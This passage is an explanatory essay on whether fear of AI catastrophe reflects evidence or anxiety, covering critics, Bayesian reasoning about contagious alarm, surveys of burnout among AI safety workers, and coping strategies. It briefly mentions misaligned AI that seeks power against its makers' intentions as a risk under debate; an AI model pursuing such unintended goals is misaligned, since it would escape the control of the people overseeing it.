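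The evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is more mixed. A third commenter had said it would be very encouraging if progress in algorithms slowed despite the wide use of capable AI coding tools. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Progress had not slowed either, and the next month the laboratory's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

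If "basically like it does today" refers to what AI can do, Valentine's condition for a pause is therefore very unlikely to be met. But in his second version, the time to reconsider comes if 2028 brings more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. This describes 2026 well, since the warnings have grown much louder and there has been no catastrophe. It would also describe the years before a real catastrophe, so it can't be used to distinguish a false alarm from a true one.

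The forecasts are slightly better evidence. If distress makes people expect AGI too soon, they should keep finding that it is further away than they thought. Valentine suggested this check himself, though he called it slow and noisy. In mid-2025 the pattern seemed to hold. Kokotajlo said that he had believed the timeline in *AI 2027* but that his estimate had moved about a year later over the previous year, to even odds by the end of 2028. He added that the change had been "really nice, psychologically". Then in 2026 his group twice brought forward its forecast for an automated coder. That is only weak evidence against Valentine, because it consists of two revisions by one small group.

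Faster AI progress does not show that the community's dread came from the evidence. Valentine told one commenter that even an excellent argument for doom could not establish whether the world was heading for catastrophe or people were projecting their terror onto AI. Another commenter replied that both could be true at once, which is a better way to put it and is close to Valentine's own best guess that the doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated". It is still unclear how much the terror adds to people's estimates of the risk, and impressive mathematics from an AI cannot settle that.

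### Measuring the people instead

Some commenters suggested ways to study the community without waiting for 2028. One proposed looking at which subjects it focuses on. The commenter considered timelines more gripping than useful, and thought the reverse was true of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. People driven by distress would then spend too much time on timelines and too little on interpretability. The commenter thought Valentine was right about a distressed group in AI safety and wrong about another group, and guessed that the distressed group was larger. But timelines also matter to anyone choosing between a long degree and an immediate job, so researchers would first have to agree on how much attention timelines deserve.

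Another commenter suggested giving people a standard mood questionnaire, or taking heart rates from their smartwatches, to see whether they felt worse once they became convinced of the danger. Researchers could also check whether people who took up exercise or meditation became less likely to believe in it. Valentine loved the idea and offered to help design a study.

The study would work best if researchers chose at random who started meditating, because people who take up meditation by themselves may already be changing their minds about other things. Suppose both groups followed the same news about AI for a year. If the meditators felt calmer and lowered their P(doom) by more than the others did, that would be good evidence that distress had been affecting their estimates. If they felt calmer but their estimates fell no further than the others', Valentine might still be right about how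 dread had harmed them, but dread probably hadn't kept their P(doom) high.

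## Whether an anxious origin counts against a belief

Several prominent critics attribute fear of AI to mood, dislike of change, social contagion or something like religion, though nobody has yet run the meditation study that Valentine offered to help design. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But the source of the fear matters if someone treats the fear itself as evidence of danger, because a fear that would arise without any danger is weak evidence, like a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast.

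### Four critics and the risks they accept

*Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a talk the economist gave on effective altruism in December 2022. Cowen said it was an interesting question, historically and sociologically, why worrying about AI had become intertwined with the movement's work against malaria. In a newspaper column, he imagined someone whose invention does three times as much good as harm. He wrote that how easily that person sleeps probably depends on personality and is a separate matter from what the invention does to society. By this reasoning, an AI pioneer's regrets are a poor guide to the effects of AI.

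In the autumn of 2026, on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen advised people with plans for regulating AI to start with China, before getting too caught up in their "moods of the day". He also said he preferred market data to "scare stories", and shared a comparison showing that cybersecurity firms' share prices had moved more between 2020 and 2023 than in recent weeks. Another post reproduced a chatbot's summary of what the designers of the first nuclear bombs had predicted. They correctly expected a Soviet bomb and huge arsenals, but many went from thinking that nuclear war would be catastrophic to thinking it fairly likely. According to the summary, they underrated how far governments would adapt. One case can't show that inventors generally exaggerate, and the designers' warnings may be part of the reason governments adapted.

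Cowen accepts that there is some risk. He said he was more pessimistic than share prices implied, but in an interview quoted in the blog post *Tyler Cowen* he said he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* complained that he does not engage with the basic argument for doom. This complaint is fair to his remarks on mood but less fair to his point about share prices, which are at least evidence about the world. But a bet on extinction pays nobody, so prices provide little evidence about its likelihood. Cowen had also challenged worried people to make predictions an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Someone who expects AI to be hugely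 profitable until shortly before a catastrophe would give the same advice.

Robin Hanson, on whose blog the community began, thinks that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023) argues that human values change along with technology, which will probably change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. Even without AI, people's descendants will then soon have very different values, and some may live alongside today's people and be more powerful than them. Hanson sees three main differences between this and the scenario in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone: the AI is made of metal and maths, it changes implausibly fast, and it is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. His Twitter followers worried far more about AIs than about future humans but could say little about why. His longer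 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), adds that some people recoil from the very idea of a metal mind.

One commenter replied that they and their friends welcome new technology but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Hanson's explanation fits such people badly, and the community has many of them, since its members hope the same technology will cure ageing. A second commenter noticed that Hanson had not listed "all humans die" among the differences. Hanson does accept a serious risk, because he thinks today's people could lose out to their successors and might not even get a peaceful retirement, but he doubts that it matters much whether the successors are machines.

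The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is much harsher. He said he wrote his 7,000-word manifesto, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the*). In the manifesto, he calls the fear a moral panic that spreads by social contagion. He divides the people behind it into "Baptists", who sincerely want restrictions, and "bootleggers", who profit from them, and he compares the most worried people to an apocalyptic cult. He accepts that bad people will use AI to do bad things, but he thinks the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity comes from confusion about what software is. In a later post quoted in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, he called the core of AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" that leads young believers to ruin their lives.

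On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok answered the claim that the warnings are motivated by profit. He pointed out that the heads of several AI companies had warned about the danger long before they had companies to promote, and that Hinton left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely. He also thinks that "our product might kill you" is a bad sales pitch. This is a good argument that the fear is sincere, but it isn't evidence against contagion or an anxious temperament, since sincere people can frighten one another into a mistake.

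Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares some of the critics' dislike of the tone but accepts that the danger is real. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he warns against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Yet he thinks the world is considerably closer to real danger than it was in 2023. He calls misalignment, in which an AI acts on goals its makers did not intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability". He believes humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

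Amodei's best argument against the pessimists is about how AI models behave, not about the pessimists' psychology. The pessimists expect training to produce an AI that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei says they are mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing instead of pursuing one narrow goal. He may be wrong, but other people can check his claim by studying the models.

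Amodei's charge of quasi-religion is harder to use. He himself begins by calling AI a "rite of passage" that will test who we are as a species, which also sounds religious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle by attacking anyone who speaks too plainly or sounds too weird. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* applies the religious explanation to optimists too, describing both camps as sects that expect machines with godlike powers. If both camps think religiously, that is no reason to prefer either one.

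### How much weight the alarm loses

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then finds out that a well-informed friend is alarmed. She thinks that people like her friend would have an 80% chance of being alarmed if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not. The alarm is then four times as likely if the danger is real. To update her belief, she multiplies her odds by four. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so

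1/9 × 4 = 4/9,

and odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

Then she learns that half the people like her friend would be alarmed whatever the facts, because of their temperament or the company they keep. The other half respond to the facts as before. The chance of alarm is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not. The ratio between these chances has fallen from 4 to 1.5, so she should now put the probability that the danger is real at about 14%.

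If all such people would be alarmed whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and her estimate returns to 10%. She should not go lower, because alarm they would have felt anyway is no evidence of safety. She could go below 10% because of their alarm only if she had some reason to think that people are less likely to be alarmed when the danger is real. However, her original 10% may itself have come partly from other people's alarm, and if so, she has to discount that too.

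Contagion matters most when many people are alarmed. If two friends became afraid independently, and each one's fear has a likelihood ratio of 4, together they would raise a 10% probability to 64%. If the second merely caught the fear from the first, the probability would rise only to 31%. So if Andreessen is right about contagion, a frightened crowd may provide little more evidence than the few people who first thought the problem through, though those few still provide some.

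The calculation changes if the woman has checked an argument herself. Suppose she has read the results of a safety test and judges them three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her estimate then rises from 10% to 25%, and she has no reason to lower it if the friend who sent her the results turns out to be afraid of everything. Andreessen asks in his essay what would count against the hypothesis that AI will kill everyone. Someone who can name a result that would have lowered their estimate can partly answer the charge that they were bound to be alarmed.

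Anxiety may also have affected her checking by making unclear results look threatening. If she would have found the test results alarming whatever they were, she should give her own conviction no more weight than the friend's. She could ask a calm colleague who disagrees with her to look for mistakes, or reread the results when she feels calmer.

One LessWrong commenter had tried something like the second of these. Part of them worried that the concern was "group mental illness", in which unhappy childhoods had taught people to distrust any assurance that the powerful are safe, and the group reinforced their gloomy predictions. But the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more it seemed to them that acknowledging AI risk was the healthiest thing they did. That counts against the idea that anxiety was producing the belief, though it is only one person's impression, and a belief formed in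 fear could survive into calmer moods out of habit. Still, anyone can easily repeat the check. Another reader suggested that the commenter consider whether such thoughts interfered with enjoying life, which is a good way to decide whether to take a break but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

A commenter on *Musk's non-missing mood* described a different sign that alarmed people might not be responding to evidence. The commenter thought people who are afraid of AI should be eager to hear a new idea for making it safe, since it might mean the problem is solvable, but had almost never seen that reaction. If most such ideas fail, though, people who have seen dozens of them might reasonably stop getting excited.

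### The same test for calm

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (2024) that in 2017 he regarded both optimism and pessimism about AI as biased distortions. The arithmetic is also the same for both. If the woman's friend is calm, and calm is four times as likely when there is no danger, her 10% should fall to about 3%. If half the people like her friend would be calm regardless of the facts, it should fall only to about 7%. If all of them would be, it should stay at 10%.

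People can be calm about AI for many reasons unrelated to the danger. Andreessen has money at stake because his firm invests in AI, as do the many people at AI companies who own shares in them. *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* says that incentives also mislead critics whose livelihoods AI threatens, and The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* says that experts have incentives for doomsaying. If we discounted the views of everyone with such an incentive, few people with an informed opinion would be left.

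Curiosity may also lead some researchers to avoid dwelling on the risk, even if they accept that it is high. In the discussion of *Musk's non-missing mood*, one commenter mentioned a report that a senior researcher kept making AI more capable because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Reputation matters as well. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) mocks the deadlier ending of *AI 2027*. He had already expressed scepticism about such scenarios in a 2018 book. His main target, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, helped to write *AI 2027* and has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Either of them would find it embarrassing to change sides, so readers will learn more from their arguments than from how confident they sound.

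The writer Andy Masley (2026) describes being drawn to calm in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*. He admits to being strongly influenced by "the type of guy I'd be" for holding a given belief. He is upbeat by temperament and likes markets and technology. When he walks past his local café or bookshop in Washington, its ordinariness seems to protect him from the strange things he has been reading about AI. He thinks the same impulses would have led him to play down both world wars before they began.

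Masley rightly doesn't conclude that the risk is high, since a bad reason for calm is not evidence of danger. But he shows that someone can notice a bias and act against it. As a teacher in early 2020, he began telling his class to take their belongings home every day about a week and a half before his school closed because of COVID. Most of the other teachers were still laughing at the idea. He had earlier gone to work on the day of an anonymous shooting threat because he knew such threats are nearly always false.

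Cowen's optimism is partly a deliberate choice. In an interview with the philosopher John Gray, quoted in *Optimism Agency*, he recommended being "resiliently optimistic" in a pragmatic and cautious way. He said people should want to do things and draw energy from doing them, which reinforces itself. That may be excellent advice about living, but if someone is cheerful because it helps them work, their mood is no better evidence about AI than the mood of someone who has always been gloomy.

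Psychologists have started to measure unwarranted calm. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* surveyed 543 people in several countries about "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI that neglects its dangers. Its measure overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively. The questionnaire may therefore mostly measure how much people like AI, and nobody can say who likes it too much without knowing how dangerous it is. Measuring excessive fear raises the same problem. AEI's *How 'Negativity Bias' Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023) blames AI fear on people's tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good, but concedes that Andreessen could be accused of looking only at the benefits.

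### Personality and worry about AI

If temperament explains much of the alarm, anxious people should be more worried about AI than others. Surveys of the general public suggest that they are. In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano studied Americans' attitudes to AI and had them briefly use a popular chatbot. People who were less neurotic (less prone to negative emotions), less lonely, more agreeable or more comfortable with technology tended to view AI more favourably. Most participants disagreed with statements predicting doom. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes a study of Arab and British participants. In both groups, people prone to worry viewed AI more negatively. The role of other traits differed between the groups. For example, agreeable people were more positive in the British group, while extraverted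 and conscientious people were more positive in the Arab one.

The link between anxiety and views of AI may not be strong. Researchers who developed a 16-question scale of attitudes to AI found that positive and negative attitudes were both at most weakly related to psychological distress. A negative view of AI is also different from a high P(doom). People can dislike AI because it writes bad poetry or might take their jobs, and many rationalists admire the technology even though they expect it to kill them.

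The reader surveys of LessWrong and of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, would be a better place to look, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of P(doom) with anxiety or neuroticism from either. Even if a comparison showed that anxious readers gave higher estimates, the estimates might have caused the anxiety. That is less likely for neuroticism, which is fairly stable over the years, although people also describe themselves as more neurotic during a bad month. A third factor could also produce both. Someone who has just moved to Berkeley for a job in AI safety might be lonely because of the move and more worried about AI because of the job.

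Researchers could learn more by measuring personality first. They might give a questionnaire to students who have barely heard of AI risk, have them all read the same arguments for and against it, and then ask them to estimate the risk. If the students who were more anxious beforehand gave higher estimates, later worry about AI could not explain the link. The result still would not show which students were closer to the truth, because the anxious ones might be overestimating the danger or the relaxed ones underestimating it.

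## What emergency mode costs the people in it

People with a high P(doom) have to decide how to live with it. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) tried to work out which changes to their lives make sense. As a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, she had heard people say they had put parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency.

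### When to borrow from the future

People can often get more done today by skipping meals, sleep or exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends. Salamon compares this to borrowing from the future. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do best to stay up all night, while someone with a year will do better by sleeping as usual.

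Whether emergency mode is worthwhile also depends on whether people know how to solve the problem. If someone will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage, long hours at a mind-numbing job may be worthwhile, because they know the money will save the home. When nobody knows the solution, people can't tell which skills it will require. Salamon thinks they should then protect the abilities that help in many situations, which people often build by reading widely, learning crafts and making friends.

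Together these two principles give four cases:

| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours or days** | Work due in five hours: skip sleep and finish it | A hiker lost at dusk: stop, save strength and look for landmarks |
| **Months or years** | A mortgage to pay: work long hours but keep sleeping | AI risk: live a mostly normal life and build broad abilities |

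Salamon says that a short deadline doesn't justify sacrificing broad abilities when people have no good plan, though she doesn't use the example of the lost hiker.

She puts AI risk among the long and poorly understood emergencies. In 2022 she would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or more than thirty years later. The lack of a good plan mattered more to her than the date. A friend of hers complained after a gathering of leading effective altruists that the guests worked for 30 organisations and all agreed that each had at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world. On those figures, all 30 together would have at most a 3% chance, yet the guests hardly discussed anything else.

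Salamon still wanted people to do the obvious safety experiments. But she also wanted a community of people who told each other the truth, finished projects together and knew a lot of science and engineering, and she didn't expect exhausted people to build one. She acknowledged that an emergency can improve someone's life by waking them up to what matters, as a brush with death sometimes does. You can tell this apart from burnout by how the person lives. Someone who has woken up exercises and takes an interest in new things, while someone who is burning out may live on stimulants and say they have no time to read a textbook.

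Many forecasts have shifted to earlier dates since 2022. Anyone who expects an automated coder by 2028 might now call AI a short emergency, but without a good plan they would be in the position of the lost hiker. An engineer with one week to test a new model before its release, however, knows what to do and when the work will end, and can reasonably work late that week. The danger is that another model arrives the following week, and the engineer never goes back to normal hours.

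### Objections to a normal life

Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that a high level of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough for a safety team to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Shlegeris tentatively suggested that such a person might do the most good, on average, by trying the 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field permanently. This would be especially true if many more people were about to join the field, because early work would then count for more.

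Whether very long hours make sense depends on how long the work will matter. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 18 months and then quits permanently will have worked about 4,700 hours. A colleague who works 35 hours a week passes that total after a little over two and a half years, and after ten years has worked nearly four times as much. Someone who expects the decisive period to end within two years therefore has a reason to choose the longer hours, provided the last hours of a 60-hour week are as useful as the first.

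Salamon agreed that the longer hours would produce more if the only thing that mattered were a single engineering project that would end in a year or two. She did not think that was the real situation, because people become more useful as they learn, and a barely hireable person adds only the difference between them and the next candidate. Much of the work also requires noticing when a project has stopped making sense, which she expected more often from people who average 35 hours. She gave no data for that, but she had previously misjudged how long her own work would matter. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five or ten years, because by then so many others would have joined that her contribution would hardly matter, but thirteen years later she thought it still did.

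A reader, steven0461, asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could help with AI more than an hour spent thinking about AI. Salamon's argument supports having people with varied skills in the community, but it doesn't show that any particular hobby beats an hour of work. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, added that much of what people do in their free time, such as watching YouTube, makes them happy for the moment without making them more capable.

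Rob Bensinger of MIRI loved the post but worried that such advice treats a healthy life and serious work on AI as opposed. A parent who saves for a child's university fees has the same reason to care whether AI will kill the child first. Bensinger also thought that many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they were less fragile than they thought and could try harder things.

Salamon replied that around 2016 she had very much wanted a child but decided to wait, because she expected powerful AI soon and thought she could help make it safe. She consulted people who might have insight into how this would affect her, and most of them thought she was handling it well, both then and a few years later. Yet she ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression", in which she found it hard to care about anything but easy to go through the motions of trying. Bensinger said her account moved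 him towards her view.

One person's memory cannot establish what caused a depression, and Salamon says the connection was very hard for her to see directly. Her story is better evidence that friends can miss this kind of harm even when looking for it. It also leaves out the child's side of the decision. A reader called Sherrinford pointed out that the discussion covered children only as something parents want, and left out whether someone who expects AGI within eight years, and thinks it will probably go badly, should have a child at all.

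Salamon was most concerned about people who lost their hobbies and serious intellectual interests after they took up AI safety or effective altruism. When a reader asked how many such people she knew, she could easily recall five who had told her this had happened to them. She thought perhaps 20 more fitted the pattern, but she was partly guessing. Another reader, Laura B, wondered whether these people were prone to depression anyway and would have neglected themselves whatever they worked on.

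### Why a cup of cocoa became a problem

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) drew on twelve years of conversations with a few hundred people who were starting to take the idea of world-changing AI seriously. She thought the experience was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

Salamon thinks that AI can upset people's everyday reasons for doing things, much as losing a religious faith can. Someone who stops believing in God may wonder for a while why they should get out of bed, because the reason they grew up with involved God and it takes some work to find the other good ones. Similarly, someone who used to buy hot cocoa without a thought, because they had nothing important to do with the money, now wonders whether buying it means they don't care about the world. They go to the beach with friends, beer and a guitar to avoid burnout, but they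 can't enjoy themselves because their friends' chatter has nothing to do with what will happen to everyone. Someone who loved mathematics for its own sake feels they should be studying machine learning. Some people began to doubt whether honesty mattered when the stakes were so high.

In 2022 Salamon added that many people had set aside days for their friends and found that they had lost the ability to enjoy those days, so the trouble was not a shortage of time.

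In a comment on the 2020 post, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the change to gaining a religion rather than losing one. People who suddenly believe they can help save the world may well feel that they should give up cocoa. His comparison explains the sacrifices better, though Pace replied that losing confidence in society's ability to cope with its problems does feel like a loss of faith.

Kaj Sotala experienced most of these effects and traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness. When suicidal friends leaned on him for help, he thought, as he did about AI, that he had no right to rest while someone else was so much worse off. He had to give up some very demanding moral ideas to recover, but he improved more thoroughly once he dealt with those older feelings. His case supports Laura B's suspicion that the vulnerability can exist before the worry about AI. It also suggests that AI is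 a particularly bad trigger, because it doesn't end the way a friend's crisis usually does.

Pace had been affected at university. For about six months, when he met with someone, he began by listing ten or fifteen possible topics and trying to rank them by usefulness, which put many people off. He later saw this as a passing difficulty, and thought the ideas had made him more capable and led to his closest friendships. His account is encouraging, but people who never recovered may have left the community, which would make them less likely to comment on a LessWrong post.

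### How common the strain is

Salamon was describing people she had met, but a 2026 survey gives some idea of how common the problem is. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling global problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on several causes, including AI, other existential risks and animal welfare. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

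Respondents most often reported trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by feeling like an impostor (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). The median respondent reported six different problems. About half (52%) said the problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But few appeared to have clinical anxiety or depression.

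These answers resemble Salamon's account of people who cannot stop and feel guilty when they try. Fear of death was much less common, at 22%, although one might expect it in people who think AI could kill them within a decade. But some respondents worked on farm animals, and Greenberg did not give separate figures for AI, so we don't know how much of the strain is due to AI.

With a sample this small, chance alone could shift most of the percentages by about ten points, but who chose to answer matters more. People who are struggling may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about psychological difficulties, which would make the figures too high. But people who had already burned out and left probably did not take part, which would make the figures too low.

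The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, had also spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described an early high, when people feel they have learned something important that few others know. Later, some of their clients settle into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, in which they check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. In a review of Salamon's 2022 post, Pace wrote that he was drawn to emergencies because they leave nothing awkward to decide, since anyone who sees a fire puts it out. Rodriguez said she had believed that she found it hard to rest only because her work mattered, but on reflection she also wanted people to admire her for working hard.

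A smaller survey covered people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, which did not mention fear of AI, 14 said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career, and another 12 sometimes did. More than 80% at least sometimes felt self-doubt, low confidence or fear of failure. However, more than half of the participants did not yet have a job in the field, and people in any field often doubt themselves when they can't find work. The obstacles participants rated highest were a lack of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors.

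### Whether the jobs are to blame

After Greenberg presented his results, a commenter on an effective altruism forum questioned whether the strain had much to do with existential risk. Ambitious young people tend to suffer in any competitive field with long hours and insecure jobs. The commenter pointed out that people in AI safety have a motive to prefer another explanation, because it is flattering to think that they suffer from the importance of their work.

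The commenter used a chatbot to find figures for early-career academics. The figures came from surveys by the journal *Nature* of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, a study of 302 Australian PhD students and a meta-analysis covering 15,626 PhD students.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Separating work from life | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
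| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of the Australian PhD students, frequently |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The questions differ too much for a close comparison. If anything, the academics may be worse off. About a quarter of the PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression, while few of Greenberg's respondents appeared to have a disorder. The 45% also includes people who only thought about cutting back.

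Another commenter used the same figures to argue the opposite. Academia is notorious for bad pay, insecure jobs and too many applicants, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The commenter argued that if people in AI safety suffer about as much without those pressures, the subject itself must be harming them.

The first commenter replied that much of AI safety is just as insecure. By one 2025 estimate, which is probably too low, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. Research fellowships were projected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026, many of them short or part-time. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that temporary work is normal in the field. Of 647 people who had done one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had also done another. MATS, a prominent fellowship, has recently accepted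 only 4–7% of applicants. Many fellowships last five months or less, while postdoctoral contracts usually run for a year or more.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI safety lacks the pressures of academia. The commenter did not claim that the danger adds no pressure of its own, and the argument does not show that. Competition and danger are also hard to separate as explanations, since people compete for these places partly because they believe the work could save the world.

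Emergency thinking can also contribute to burnout indirectly, by making working conditions worse. Pace said that the burnout he had seen came from poor working conditions, such as heavy pressure with little power, or from false promises of support and community. Salamon replied that she had sometimes heard people justify leaving bad conditions in place by saying that AI was an emergency and managers had no time to fix them.

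Where people live may matter too. In the Bay Area, someone can leave an AI safety office, go home to housemates who work on AI and then go to a party where everyone talks about it. That person could have trouble getting their mind off AI even if they don't feel much dread.

A better survey would ask the same people about their contracts, their hours and their P(doom). If people with permanent jobs and a high P(doom) were as strained as those on three-month fellowships, their belief in the danger would probably be causing some of the strain. If the strain mostly disappeared once people had permanent jobs, funders could relieve much of it by paying for longer contracts.

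### Psychotic breakdowns and the dispute over their cause

A few people in the community have suffered far worse than burnout. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) described a psychotic episode she had in October 2017, after two years as a researcher at MIRI. She had been taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent a week or two in psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months after that. While she was ill, she believed she was evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world. For several days she hardly moved, because she was afraid moving would hurt the people around her.

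Taylor thinks life at MIRI shaped her beliefs. In 2017 its leaders started to expect human-level AI sooner, and the organisation became very secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, because discussing the question openly might bring AI sooner. Over time she came to feel that making AI safe was uniquely her job. She writes that it is hardly surprising she began to think her own mind could help destroy the world, after she had spent more than a year seriously considering that a blog post could.

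She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality who had spent time in psychiatric institutions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected in the comments that she had left out the most important cause. He attributed most or perhaps all of the cases to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, and to a group he considered its offshoot. According to Alexander, Vassar's circle encouraged people to take psychedelic drugs and to distrust mainstream institutions, including psychiatry. He acknowledged he did not have hard evidence for all of this. Another community member, who had known Vassar well and had a breakdown in 2017, replied that Vassar had nothing to do with causing it.

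Many readers sided with Alexander. Taylor's post had more than 200 points before his comment appeared. By the time she answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her post had fallen to 61 points, while his comment had 382. But few of the people who voted could have known what had made her ill.

The two accounts can both be partly right, since drugs, secrecy, frightening beliefs and several days without sleep could all have contributed. The content of her delusions doesn't show what caused them, because people who become psychotic often draw on whatever already fills their lives. A believer may think that God is speaking to them even if religion did not make them ill. Nobody can say whether four cases is unusually high either, because nobody knows how many people to count. Four cases would be 2% of a circle of 200 people but only 0.2% of one of 2,000. Many of those involved were also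 young adults, the age group in which psychosis most often begins.

MIRI's secrecy may have done harm even if it did not make anyone ill. If Taylor describes it correctly, a researcher who began to have strange and frightening ideas about her work had fewer colleagues to check them with. Taylor still does not regret going there. She had turned down a job at Google and decided against a PhD, and she has no reason to think either would have been better for her.

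## Methods for staying calm without denying the danger

Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for a worrying thought. Someone who fears that a friend no longer likes them because of an unanswered text may list the reasons for and against, and feel better on seeing how weak the evidence is. Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this exercise does little for people who work on existential risk, because they have usually already thought hard about the evidence and concluded that the danger is real.

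Therapists who treat dying patients have the same difficulty. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) for people with advanced progressive illness* (2023), Gibson Watt, Gillanders and colleagues point out that these patients' concerns are often valid, so it is unrealistic to try to talk them out of their thoughts.

The exercise can still help someone who has picked up a P(doom) at parties and never examined it. Greenberg also thinks that anyone certain of doom is overconfident. But a person who weighs the evidence carefully and arrives at 25% still has to live with that estimate. Rationalist writers have proposed ways to do this by changing something other than the estimate, such as the person's goal, their source of motivation or how they treat their own distress.

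### A goal within reach

In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's survival had become so unlikely that people who aimed for it would struggle to stay motivated. He suggested that they aim instead to improve the odds, however poor they remained, and he called each improvement dignity. He measured it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% adds a point, as does raising it from 33% to 50%.

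A higher chance of survival always means higher odds, so someone comparing two plans will prefer the same one whether they aim to raise the chance or the odds. Aiming to raise the odds mainly changes whether they feel they are making progress. One reader added that people may find it easier to see which of two plans is more dignified than to compare two chances that both look like zero.

The scale is a poor guide to how hard to work, though. One point adds 17 percentage points to a 33% chance of survival but only a hundredth of a percentage point to a 0.01% chance. Yudkowsky's own behaviour reflected this. He had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, but by 2022 he had burned himself out to some degree and was trying a little less hard.

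*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky changed the goal. People who think that nothing they do is likely to work often do nothing. They could try to change this tendency, but few people manage it. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably succeed, but a false belief affects other beliefs. For example, a researcher who decides that one safety technique is bound to work may conclude that nobody needs a treaty to slow AI development. Changing the goal does less damage because it leaves people's beliefs about the world unchanged.

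Yudkowsky was especially critical of people who assume something convenient on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. They seldom stop at one assumption. If someone makes four, each independent and 30% likely, the chance that all four are true is less than 1%, and a plan that needs all of them is nearly worthless.

Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, has a habit that sounds similar. She feels sad about the possible futures in which nothing could have helped, then acts as if she is in one where her work can make a difference. That is a reasonable way to choose what to do, because her choice of work only affects the outcome in those futures. It would become the mistake Yudkowsky warns against if she also started to predict that things would go well.

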